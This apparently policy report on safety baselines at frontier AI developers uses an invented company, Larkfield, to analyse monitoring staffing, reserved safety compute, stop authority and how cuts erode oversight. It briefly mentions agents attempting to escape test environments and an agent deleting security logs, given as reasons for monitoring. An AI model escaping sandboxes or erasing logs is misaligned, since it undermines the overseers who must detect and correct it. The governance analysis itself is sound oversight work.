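A developer also couldn't rely on people to watch every test, since Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations run many thousands of times. Suppose Larkfield had 1,000 agents working at once in a single evaluation. If one person could follow 20 of them, which is probably generous, watching them all would take 50 people at a time. Staffing those 50 seats around the clock would take 300 people, or 12% of Larkfield's workforce, before allowing for handovers.

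Software has to do most of this monitoring. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If the classifier works reliably, the company may need only an on-call engineer instead of someone on shift around the clock, because the immediate danger will have passed before the engineer responds.

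Somebody still has to find out whether other agents did the same thing without setting off the classifier, and whether anyone outside the company needs a warning. *On-Call*, a later chapter of Google's guidance, says that most Google teams have not automated all their operational work, so problems the software can't resolve in ordinary services also have to go to a person. Larkfield could test this part of its cover by triggering a realistic alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, without warning the people on the rota, and timing how long somebody with the right skills takes to start work.

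## What it means to reserve computing power for safety work

A safety baseline also needs to include reserved compute, which is computing power set aside for safety work. Other teams cannot take it without a recorded decision. Otherwise, a developer could fill every safety post and still leave the staff unable to do their work because other teams are using all the chips.

### Why chips belong on the list

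Most technical safety work involves running models. Evaluators put a model through thousands of tasks. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, run it repeatedly and record its internal activity. Alignment researchers often have to train models too. The plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) included training misaligned models on purpose, to check that the company's methods could detect them.

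Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, halving a team's compute slows progress as much as losing 43% of its researchers, or about ten of Larkfield's 24 alignment researchers. The exponents describe research that makes AI more capable, and some alignment research may need less compute. But in any formula of this kind, a team with no compute makes no progress, however many people it has.

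Chips are also easier to take from a safety team than people are. Moving an evaluator to a product team involves talking to the evaluator, while moving chips may only require changing a setting in the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which chips and when. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it can move between research, training new models, paying customers and internal needs. Anthropic adds that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so extra chips for one team usually mean fewer for another.

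Suppose Larkfield uses 50,000 of its 100,000 chips to make its models more capable, 40,000 to serve customers and 10,000 for safety work (all invented figures). In Gan's main scenario, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute. On that assumption, moving the 10,000 safety chips to capability research would make that research only about 10% faster, while safety research would stop. A manager trying to meet a launch date might still want to move them.

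### The five terms of a reservation

A promise to reserve compute has to settle five things:

| Term | What it settles | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | How much computing power safety work gets | 10% |
| Denominator | What the 10% is a percentage of | All chips in use, owned or rented, counted monthly |
| Hardware | Which chips | The same mix of old and new as the whole company |
| Priority | What happens when demand clashes | Safety jobs start within an hour and can interrupt other work |
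| Override | Who can lend the chips to another team | The chief executive, in writing, with a return date |

If Larkfield left any of these open, it could keep the promise on paper while its safety teams went without.

The choice of denominator can affect the size of the reserve more than the choice of percentage. Ten per cent of all Larkfield's chips is 10,000. Ten per cent of the 60,000 it uses for research, including safety research, is 6,000. If Larkfield owned 30,000 chips and rented the rest, 10% of the chips it owned would be 3,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent their compute, so what they use differs from what they own. A commitment to a share of spending is looser still, because a company could meet it by paying salaries and provide no chips.

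Hardware matters because newer chips do much more work than older ones. Suppose Larkfield filled the reserve with its 10,000 oldest chips, each a quarter as fast as the others. They would do the work of 2,500 new ones, so the reserve would really be 2.7% of the company's computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, recommend converting all chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100s. That corrects for speed, but the newest model, which the evaluators most need to test, may still be too large to run well on old chips.

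If safety jobs have the lowest priority, the scheduler will run them only when nobody else wants the chips. But keeping 10,000 chips idle between releases would be wasteful. Larkfield could lend idle chips to jobs that can stop at short notice, such as generating training data, as long as safety teams could reclaim the chips within an hour.

The override term covers longer loans. These are sometimes justified, such as when an outage cuts off hospitals. But if no named person has to sign, the decision falls to whoever can put the most pressure on the engineers who run the scheduler.

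### How a ten per cent reserve can disappear

The number of chips Larkfield reserves (10,000), like its number of evaluators (52), should come from an estimate of the work. If testing one model takes 40,000 chip-weeks (a chip-week is one chip running for one week), testing two models in the same ten weeks takes 8,000 chips. The other 2,000 are for alignment experiments.

If Larkfield triples its fleet to 300,000 chips and the reserve stays at 10,000, the share falls from 10% to 3.3%. Fleets do grow fast, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Whether the lower share matters depends on how Larkfield uses the new chips. If it only serves more customers with the same models, a reserve of 10,000 may still be enough. If it builds models that take three times as much compute to run, testing one model would need 12,000 chips, more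 than the entire reserve.

A reserve that stays at 10% of the fleet avoids this problem but can still fail if the chips are unavailable when safety teams need them. Suppose Larkfield lends out the full 10% once, for the six weeks before a double launch. The average share for the year falls only to 8.8% (10% × 46 ÷ 52), but the evaluators get 40,000 of the 100,000 chip-weeks they should have had during the ten-week testing period. Larkfield could bring the yearly average back to 10% by giving its safety teams 11.3% in the other 46 weeks, although most of the extra chips would arrive after the models were already with customers.

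### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise of this kind dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" on the problem over the next four years.

A safety team at OpenAI never received the computing power the company had promised it, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about half a dozen anonymous sources. The sources said the team got far less than 20% through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned them down. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

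OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which fits the sources' account. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker report put the figure at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

The pledge left most of the five terms open:

| Term | What the pledge settled | What it left open |
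|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% over four years | How much in each year |
| Denominator | Compute secured by July 2023 | Whether "secured" included chips on order |
| Hardware | Nothing | Whether old chips would do |
| Priority | Nothing | Whether the team could go ahead of product work |
| Override | Nothing | Who could refuse the team, and on what grounds |

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. If Larkfield had made the same pledge with 100,000 chips, it could have provided 20,000, 5,000 or 1,000 chips in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule.

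The pledge was also measured against OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, so even if OpenAI had honoured it in full, it would have become a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grew. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team specifically. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many others to contribute, so it could have counted the compute they used toward the pledge.

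The team's shortage of compute does not strictly prove that OpenAI broke its four-year promise. More than three years remained when the team closed, and OpenAI could in theory have provided most of the compute at the end. But the promise's wording also gave the researchers almost nothing to enforce while they still needed the compute.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

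The paper argues that problems such as making models honest, or understanding how they work inside, probably won't be solved just by training bigger, more capable models. These problems need dedicated research, and so far they have had little. The paper cites estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. It also argues that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. The fraction of computing power it proposes reflects a view that safety deserves funding comparable to capabilities, and is not derived from an estimate of what the research would cost.

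This is a good case for spending much more on safety than companies did in 2023, but a weaker one for spending a third. The proposal also leaves open how much computing power to reserve, because it covers budgets, which include salaries and equipment as well as chips.

One objection is that setting a share of compute for safety, like setting a share of staff, encourages developers to relabel other work as safety. Larkfield's safety teams use 10,000 of its 60,000 research chips, or one sixth. If it reclassified 10,000 chips' worth of work on making its models follow instructions more reliably, the share would rise to one third with no change in how the chips were used. The label might be defensible, since reliability is part of safety as well as something customers pay for. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development,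 predicts that most research will be a mixture of safety and capabilities.

Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err on the side of counting such work as capability research. This makes it harder to relabel capability research as safety work, but it could discourage useful safety research that also improves capabilities.

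The AI Futures Project would instead require companies to publish the results and most of the code from work done on their safety compute. A company that used those chips for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But a company might keep its most advanced methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and it would then learn less about its real models. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raising it to perhaps 25% once the rules work.

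The other objection is that a fixed share, like a fixed staffing ratio, ignores need. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) would tie the requirement to a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, so the 25% would apply only to considerably stronger models. Tying the requirement to capability makes sense, but the percentage is based partly on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs spent on safety, which is a poor guide to how many chips an alignment experiment needs. IFP, an American think tank, proposes moving compute and staff to safety or to serving users when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold.

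Gan's economic model partly supports fixed shares. A company that had to choose a constant share before knowing how well safety research works did almost as well as one that chose afterwards, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities. But this result only compares constant shares with one another, and the same model supports giving safety research more compute relative to customers early on, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage.

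### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

No frontier developer seems to have published a reservation in 2025 or 2026 that settles all five terms. Anthropic has come closest to reporting its actual use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the company's 6% estimate for 13–20 July 2026. At Larkfield, the same share of research compute would be 3,600 chips, or 3.6% of the fleet.

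Anthropic deserves credit for stating the denominator, which makes the figure usable. But the figure covers only one week, so readers can't tell from it whether safety teams had chips in the weeks before a release, and it is not a commitment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like this one, which would make later figures more credible.

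OpenAI's most recent figure is also 20%, but it is the company's estimate of the extra computing power needed to run its new monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities.

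Monitoring of this kind is valuable, but it is part of operating the models, and the computing power it uses rises and falls with how much they do. It provides no chips for alignment experiments. A company that counted monitoring towards a 20% safety share could meet the target without doing any safety research, so a baseline should list monitoring separately.

### A share, an amount or a service level

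Larkfield could write its reservation as a share of its compute, as an absolute amount, or as a guaranteed service level. A service level is a promise about the work, for example that every required test run will start within two days of the request and finish within ten.

| Rule | Main strength | Main weakness | What an auditor can check from scheduler logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Grows with the company | Rewards relabelling, and averages hide gaps | Safety teams' chip-hours as a percentage of the total, if the logs cover every chip |
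| Absolute amount | Protects a known need | Becomes too small as models grow | How many chips of each type safety teams could use each day |
| Service level | Follows the work | The company can shorten the list of required tests | When each run was requested, started and finished |

The service level is the easiest to check. The auditor needs the list of required tests and the times in the log, and doesn't have to decide on a denominator or what counts as safety research. The service level also deals with the six-week loan, because the delayed tests would show up at once.

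A promise to limit how long safety tests wait for computing power has to cover every run rather than the average. If 190 of 200 test runs start after one day and the other ten wait three weeks, the average wait is two days. Those ten could be the large, expensive tests of the most dangerous abilities, since large jobs are the hardest to schedule.

A service level suits alignment research less well, because nobody can list all the experiments in advance. An absolute amount works better. Larkfield could guarantee 2,000 current-generation chips and review the number before each much larger training run. It could also report the share as a warning sign. Larkfield should have to explain a fall from 10% to 3.3%, even though the fall would not prove that safety work was short of compute.

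### What scheduler logs can and cannot prove

Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Its use leaves detailed records, unlike a researcher's attention. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job with its owner, the type of chip, the time it ran and the chip-hours it used. For research jobs, the log would also point to the code and data. To check which jobs got priority, an auditor would also need to know when each job was requested and whether it was interrupted. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool announced in November 2026 for tracking and stopping AI workloads, so some of this record-keeping may already exist.

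The auditor would first have to check that the log is complete. Larkfield's 100,000 chips provide 16.8 million chip-hours a week. If the log accounts for 15.6 million, the other 1.2 million, about 7%, were either idle or missing from the record. Some idle chips are normal, because companies keep spares and take time to switch on new equipment. Dean and Larsen use 7% in their example. But a gap that size could also hide most of a safety reserve. The calculation would not include chips that a company rents elsewhere and never logs.

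Dean and Larsen think auditors could use extra checks to limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead them. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, the error would be more than half the size of Larkfield's reserve. Such an audit could detect that a company had stopped safety work altogether, but might not distinguish a reserve of 10% from one of 6%.

The log also doesn't show whether a job labelled "safety" was really safety work. To check this, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a fifth of the compute in that category went to mislabelled work, the chance that none of the 30 projects would be mislabelled is about 0.1% (0.8^30). If only a twentieth did, the chance is 21%. Sampling would expose large-scale relabelling if readers could recognise it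 from the descriptions, but small amounts could go unnoticed for a while.

They also suggest a report every two weeks. Larkfield's six-week loan would then affect at least three reports in a row instead of disappearing into a yearly average.

Even a complete and accurate log leaves out the jobs that nobody submitted. If managers turn down enough requests, researchers may stop asking, and the queue will look short because the team has given up on its larger experiments. Larkfield should record refused requests, and an auditor should ask the researchers what they would have run with more chips.

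## Who can stop a release, and whom they answer to

A company can still release a model after a safety team with enough people and chips finds a serious fault in it. A safety baseline therefore also has to record who holds stop authority (the power to halt or delay a training run, release or deployment on safety grounds) and whom they answer to.

### Four kinds of authority

When a policy gives a safety team "authority" over releases, the word could mean any of four powers. Imagine that nine days before a launch, Larkfield's evaluators find that the new model sometimes gives real help with a biological weapon. The head of product wants to launch anyway.

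| Power | What the head of safety can do | Who settles the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give an opinion before the decision | The head of product |
| Escalation | Take the objection to the chief executive or the board | The chief executive or the board, if they act before the launch |
| Delay | Hold the launch for a limited time | Somebody more senior, while the launch waits |
| Veto | Refuse the launch | The head of safety |

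The power to escalate an objection to the board is much weaker without the power to delay the release. If Larkfield's board meets every two months, an objection raised nine days before a launch will probably reach the directors after customers have the model. The power to delay is also weak without a route to the board, because the head of product can wait for the delay to run out. Together, the two powers move the decision to people who have less at stake in the launch date. This achieves most of what a veto would, without making one employee the final judge.

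A baseline should set rules for consultation, escalation and delay for every decision that is hard to reverse. Companies can reasonably differ on who makes the final decision. It could be the chief executive, a committee or the board, as long as the baseline names the decision-maker and that person or group doesn't also run the launch.

The details of the delay also need to be in writing. At Larkfield, the head of safety might be able to hold a launch for 14 days. Only the chief executive could lift the hold early, and only by sending written reasons to the board. If the 14 days passed without a decision, the hold would continue, because otherwise the chief executive could approve a launch by ignoring the objection.

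Models that are already running need a rule that lets staff act faster. An on-call responder who sees an AI agent deleting security logs at 3 a.m. should be able to stop it first and explain afterwards. Someone senior can decide later whether to restart it.

### What British nuclear operators keep separate

ONR's rule is that no individual should both run an activity and oversee it. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) applies a similar separation to whole teams, distinguishing advice from independent challenge. Advisers help managers make a good decision and may have a stake in it. Independent challengers question the decision and require managers to justify it. They must have no line responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no part in developing the idea they are challenging.

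An evaluator at Larkfield can usefully spend six weeks helping a product team redesign its safeguards, but someone else should judge whether the new safeguards are good enough.

ONR also expects a clear line of control from the corporate body that holds the licence down to the work on site, with responsibilities defined so that nobody has room to improvise in normal conditions. An auditor at Larkfield should be able to trace responsibility from the board, through named people, to the engineer who makes a model available to customers. A launch committee could easily break that line if each member assumed another had checked the biological tests.

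The people who provide independent challenge need enough staff of their own. They report directly to the most senior safety director and have access to the board through that director. They may examine any area and advise managers to halt an activity. Managers can reject the advice, but ONR suggests that licensees consider requiring a formal reply to every letter of concern, with reasons if managers decide not to act.

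ONR looks for arrangements that require the independent team's agreement to significant steps, such as returning a plant to service. The industry's own guide, the Safety Directors' Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), describes something weaker than a veto, which it calls "concurrence". The reviewer gives an objective view on whether the evidence supports a decision, and the manager should take that view into account but "remains ultimately responsible". The two positions are compatible if the plant stays shut while a disagreement goes up to the chief executive or the board, which lets the independent team delay a restart but not veto it.

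The Forum also wants the independent team's mandate endorsed at the top of the organisation. The team's members can go anywhere and speak to anyone, and any exclusion needs approval at the same level. For example, Larkfield's head of product could not declare an unreleased model off limits without that approval.

A UK nuclear operator can manage without an internal veto partly because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can stop the work. Few AI developers have a regulator with that power, so their internal arrangements for stopping a release matter more.

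### The chief risk officer in a bank

Banks have a similar problem, since traders and executives can earn large bonuses from risks that cause losses only years later. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, addresses it partly through the chief risk officer. Its current principles date from July 2015 (BIS, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, 2023). *Corporate governance* (2026), the Committee's latest text, says the officer's department should have "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board".

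| Requirement | In a bank | A possible equivalent at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Stature | The officer takes part in key decisions, such as those on new products | The head of safety helps plan launches from the start |
| Independence | The officer runs no business that earns revenue and holds no second executive job | The head of safety does not also run product or research |
| Resources | The department has enough qualified staff, and the board approves its budget | The head of product cannot cut the safety budget |
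| Access | The officer reports directly to the board or its risk committee, and can meet it without executives present | The head of safety meets the board alone before each release |

The board or its risk committee should approve any decision to dismiss the officer. The bank should then disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Each country applies these guidelines as it sees fit. Bahrain's central bank has made them binding, and its rule covers removal "for any reason" (CBB, 2018).

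Under these rules, a bank can still dismiss its risk officer, but it must announce the dismissal, and its supervisor hears the reasons. A similar rule would be useful at Larkfield, which would be most tempted to replace its head of safety during a dispute about a launch. Larkfield could also keep any hold in force after the person who imposed it leaves, until the board has reviewed it. It should treat a resignation like a dismissal, because a company that wants to avoid an announcement can press somebody to resign. Larkfield has no supervisor to hear the reasons, so the departing head could give them to the independent board committee that the White House accord calls for.

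The Basel Committee also points out that a risk officer who sits on the committee that approves loans may later have to criticise a loan they supported. Some banks therefore let the officer veto loans but not approve them. A head of safety who had approved a launch would have a similar reason to play down faults that appeared later, so Larkfield might do better to record only whether the head of safety objected.

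### Whether independence changes risk-taking

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) provides the best evidence that a strong risk officer makes a difference. It covers 72 American bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank every year on six facts, including whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how often the board's risk committee met.

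They then compared the scores with each bank's tail risk, measured as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in the following year. The average across the sample was 4.7%. In a comparison across banks, a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had a tail risk 5.4% lower, so the average fall would be about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, tail risk was 13.2% lower, so the average fall would be about 4.1%.

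This reduction is modest but useful. It may not all be due to the risk officer, because a bank that becomes more cautious may both strengthen its controls and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests suggesting that changes in caution could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. They also found that banks with large losses in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their controls more than others afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is slow to change.

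The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large American banks to appoint a chief risk officer, and somewhat smaller ones to set up a risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them. It found that neither the officer nor the committee significantly reduced risk, and one of the methods gave weak evidence that having a chief risk officer increased it.

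Both results can be right, because the law made banks create a position, while the earlier study mostly measured how much standing that position had. By 2008 every bank in the earlier sample had a chief risk officer, on a broad definition of the job, so the banks differed in things like the officer's rank and pay. A developer that appointed a head of safety only to satisfy an auditor should probably expect the weaker result.

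Neither study tested the reporting line directly. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better stock returns in 2007 and 2008. That fits the Basel model, but the finding covers only share prices in one crisis. As with the nurse staffing research, the numbers don't apply to frontier developers, because their disasters should be too rare to count.

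### Who decides at five developers

Anthropic is unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors and, according to Anthropic (2026), provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trustees hold no shares and are independent of the company's managers and investors.

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, Anthropic has published risk reports that give its reasons for going ahead with a model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Trust must both approve a decision that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists in the industry. This gives each of them a veto, but only over decisions that Anthropic justifies in this way. How managers present the case for a model could therefore determine whether the board and the Trust have to vote on it.

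Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, provides for outsiders to review the risk reports. An earlier version committed to a process for staff to report breaches anonymously. Such a process gives people other than the head of safety a way to escalate a concern.

The Trust's influence over the board depends on a narrow majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026), describes the board as of 7 October 2026. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who breaks ties. If the two groups had disagreed about a release, the shareholder-elected directors would have won on Amodei's tie-break, whereas with the seat filled they would have lost by four votes to three.

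Two weeks later, the headline of *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) still described the Trust as controlling the board. According to the article, Anthropic's planned stock market listing will put increasing pressure on the structure. loops expects the company to change its certificate of incorporation again just before the listing.

The other four companies describe their arrangements in frameworks they often revise, so each row below covers only the version with the date shown.

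| Developer and date | Who advises | Who decides | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone they designate | A committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not named | Internal councils approve the response when a model nears a dangerous capability | Not specified |
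| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not named | Not named, though individual "risk owners" are responsible for particular risks | Not specified |

OpenAI's version was the clearest about who made the final decision. Its safety group had a consultative role, and the board could override the chief executive. But once a model has been released, the board can only withdraw it, and customers may already have misused it by then. Meta's and Google DeepMind's versions named a group that could refuse permission, but did not specify how an evaluator who disagreed with that group could reach the board.

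Reorganisations can also change these arrangements even if the framework stays the same. When OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026, for example, the main question for stop authority was whether release advisers now answered to someone who wanted the releases to go ahead.

### A new boss and no lost staff

Larkfield's head of safety used to report to the chief executive but now reports to the head of product, whose bonus depends partly on launching on time. Every evaluator and researcher keeps their job, and the safety teams keep their 10,000 chips, so Larkfield can serve as a test of whether the change in reporting line matters.

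On the day after the change, the evaluators can run every test they could run the day before. If safety capability meant only the ability to find faults, it would not have fallen. But Larkfield also has to act on what the evaluators find, and that depends on several decisions:

| Decision | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a hold on a launch | Chief executive | Head of product |
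| Scheduling two launches together | Head of product, if the head of safety agrees | Head of product |
| Hiring evaluators | Chief executive | Head of product |
| Setting the head of safety's pay | Chief executive | Head of product |
| Reporting test results to the board | Head of safety | Head of product |
| Lending safety chips to other teams | Chief executive | Chief executive |

Capability has fallen, mainly because of the first row. Before the move, a serious finding stopped the launch until the chief executive had looked at it. Now the head of product can lift the hold the same afternoon, and the chief executive may never hear about it. The board might not hear either, since its information comes from the same person. The head of product also both runs and oversees launches, which ONR's separation rule is meant to prevent.

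Changing who sets the head of safety's pay would probably take longer to have an effect. After a year or two of appraisals by someone who has a launch to deliver, the head of safety will have a good idea which objections are welcome, even if nobody has ordered them to keep quiet.

Larkfield could estimate the damage from its own history. Suppose that over its last 12 releases, the head of safety asked for four delays, the head of product opposed all four, and the chief executive granted three. Under the new arrangement, those three models would probably have launched on schedule. An auditor could look at what the evaluators found during the three delays. The loss is serious if they found a way round the biological safeguards, but smaller than it looks if they found nothing important.

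A reasonable argument for the move is that a head of product who has to answer for safety results can't treat safety as another department's problem, and that evaluators who sit with the product teams will hear about risky features months earlier. ONR accepts advisers who work inside the organisation they advise, provided they also have a formal reporting line to the director accountable for nuclear safety.

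Larkfield could get most of these benefits by moving only the evaluators who advise product teams and leaving a smaller group outside to challenge launches. Or it could make the full move and lose little, as long as the chief executive keeps the power to lift holds, the board still decides pay, and the head of safety still reports to the directors. The move wouldn't affect the chips, for example, because Larkfield's rules already allow only the chief executive to lend them.

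The baseline should therefore record who makes each of these decisions as well as the reporting line. Otherwise Larkfield could take away the head of safety's power to delay a launch without the change showing on the organisation chart.

### The case against strong stop authority

The most common complaint about the power to stop a release is that it slows a company down. Compliance Week's *All Chief Risk Officer articles* lists a report that Lloyds Banking Group was cutting risk staff after an internal review reportedly found that risk management was a "blocker" to its strategic transformation. Delays at an AI developer can also harm people outside the company. Customers may need the new model, and it may be safer than the one it replaces.

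A time limit on holds keeps this cost down. If Larkfield's head of safety held one release a year for 14 days, and each hold cost the company $30 million, preventing one $3 billion incident in every 100 holds would cover the cost, even if the other 99 were false alarms. This result depends heavily on the $3 billion figure, which is invented, and a large enough figure would justify holding every release forever. Larkfield should therefore require the head of safety to name the fault behind each hold and the test or repair that would resolve it.

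Separation can also leave safety staff out of touch, because people who never build models may miss what an engineer would notice, and product teams may stop telling them things. The usual remedy is to move people between jobs. The Safety Directors' Forum encourages larger organisations to rotate their independent reviewers through operational roles so that they don't become "stale". The Basel Committee sees similar benefits when staff move between business and risk teams, but says that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. Larkfield would find that rule hard to follow in its scarcest specialities. It has only one biologist who can judge whether a laboratory method would work, and nobody to check that person's advice.

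A safety officer might even make other people less careful. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks took more risk after hiring a chief risk officer, judging by their use of derivatives between 1995 and 2010. The researchers attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks elsewhere. A product team at Larkfield could similarly stop looking for faults because it expected the safety team to catch them. ONR says independent challenge must not replace the line manager's own responsibility for safety. Larkfield could apply this by having the launch manager sign a statement that the model is safe before the independent reviewers see it.

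Critics may also doubt that a head of safety would dare to veto a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars, since they might lose their job for it. If Larkfield's veto goes unused for 12 releases, product teams may be fixing problems early because they know about the veto, or the head of safety may be afraid to use it. The written objections can show which explanation is right. If the head of safety objected 20 times and 12 of the objections led to repairs or later launch dates, the veto may well be working without being used. If there were no objections, an auditor should ask the evaluators privately what they had wanted to raise. The fear of using a veto is also a reason to prefer a power to delay launches, because a head of safety can hold a launch for two weeks, turn out to be wrong and still have the standing to do it again.

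## How to judge whether a cut breaches the baseline

Over a year, a frontier developer will probably lose some of the people, skills, computing power or authority that its safety baseline lists. Each loss is a cut, whether somebody decided on it or let it happen. A cut breaches the baseline if it leaves a safety function without what the baseline requires for it and no other measure adequately makes up for the loss.

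### Why the number alone does not settle it

If one evaluator resigns, Larkfield has 51 evaluators against a baseline of 52, which is not a breach in itself. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum notes that the number of people present on a given day can fall below the baseline without affecting safety, since leave and training are a normal part of work. ONR also accepts longer gaps that the company understands, has covered and is closing. If Larkfield's next launch is six months away and a replacement starts in two months, the missing evaluator matters little.

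An auditor who only counted people could also miss a breach. Suppose Larkfield loses the one biologist who can judge whether a laboratory method would work, and hires a cyber specialist the same week. It still has 52 evaluators, but nobody can tell whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous or nonsense.

A better check is whether the safety work is getting done. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) lists indirect signs for inspectors to watch for that a company is short of money for safety, such as vacancies that stay open, late maintenance and unfunded plant improvements. At Larkfield, the signs might be tests that slip until after a launch, or odd results that nobody has investigated.

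### How nuclear operators rate a change

Nuclear licensees presume that a change may affect safety, then rate it by the harm that could follow if managers planned it or carried it out badly. They ignore any measures they plan to take to reduce the risk.

Rating a cut without counting those measures stops managers from choosing how much scrutiny they get. Suppose a Larkfield manager wants to cut 12 evaluators and use contractors before each launch. If the rating counted the contractors, the cut would look minor and get little review, and reviewers might not check whether the contractors were available or knew how to test a model. If the manager has to leave them out of the rating, reviewers will look at the cut closely and can decide for themselves how much the contractors would help.

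When a change falls between two categories, ONR expects the company to choose the higher one. Somebody independent also checks the rating. This table combines ONR's example categories with the approvers that the Forum suggests:

| Category | Possible harm if handled badly | Example | Typical approver | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major, on and off the site | Large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a safety function | Director or board member | Must agree before the change goes ahead |
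| 2 | Significant, across much or all of the site | Significant cut to a team with a safety role | Functional director | Gets at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on agreeing first |
| 3 | Minor, in one plant or department | Small cut to a team | Sponsor of the change | Samples the company's register of changes |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving when a project ends | Line manager | Samples the register |

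ONR expects few changes to reach Category 1, and it can also call in changes from the two lowest categories.

A frontier developer should rate a change by the harm it could cause, even if it involves only one person. Most of ONR's examples move up a category as more people are affected, but that number would be a poor guide at Larkfield, where losing one biologist could weaken the tests on every model.

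### Large cuts in small pieces

A manager could avoid scrutiny by splitting a large cut into several small ones, which the nuclear industry calls "salami slicing". Suppose Larkfield removes 12 of its 52 evaluators, three each quarter. The full team can do 364 person-weeks of work in the ten weeks before a double launch, and the launch needs 360. Each cut looks small, but the first already leaves the team 17 person-weeks short, and by the fourth quarter it is 80 short.

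ONR tells inspectors to search the register for linked changes that the company should have assessed together. A company can make a large change in stages if it first assesses the whole change and says what the end result will be.

Managers can also produce the same result by accident. One might cut the engineers who maintain the test software while another lends out the chips the tests run on, without either knowing about the other's decision. ONR therefore expects senior managers to review the combined effect of all recent changes.

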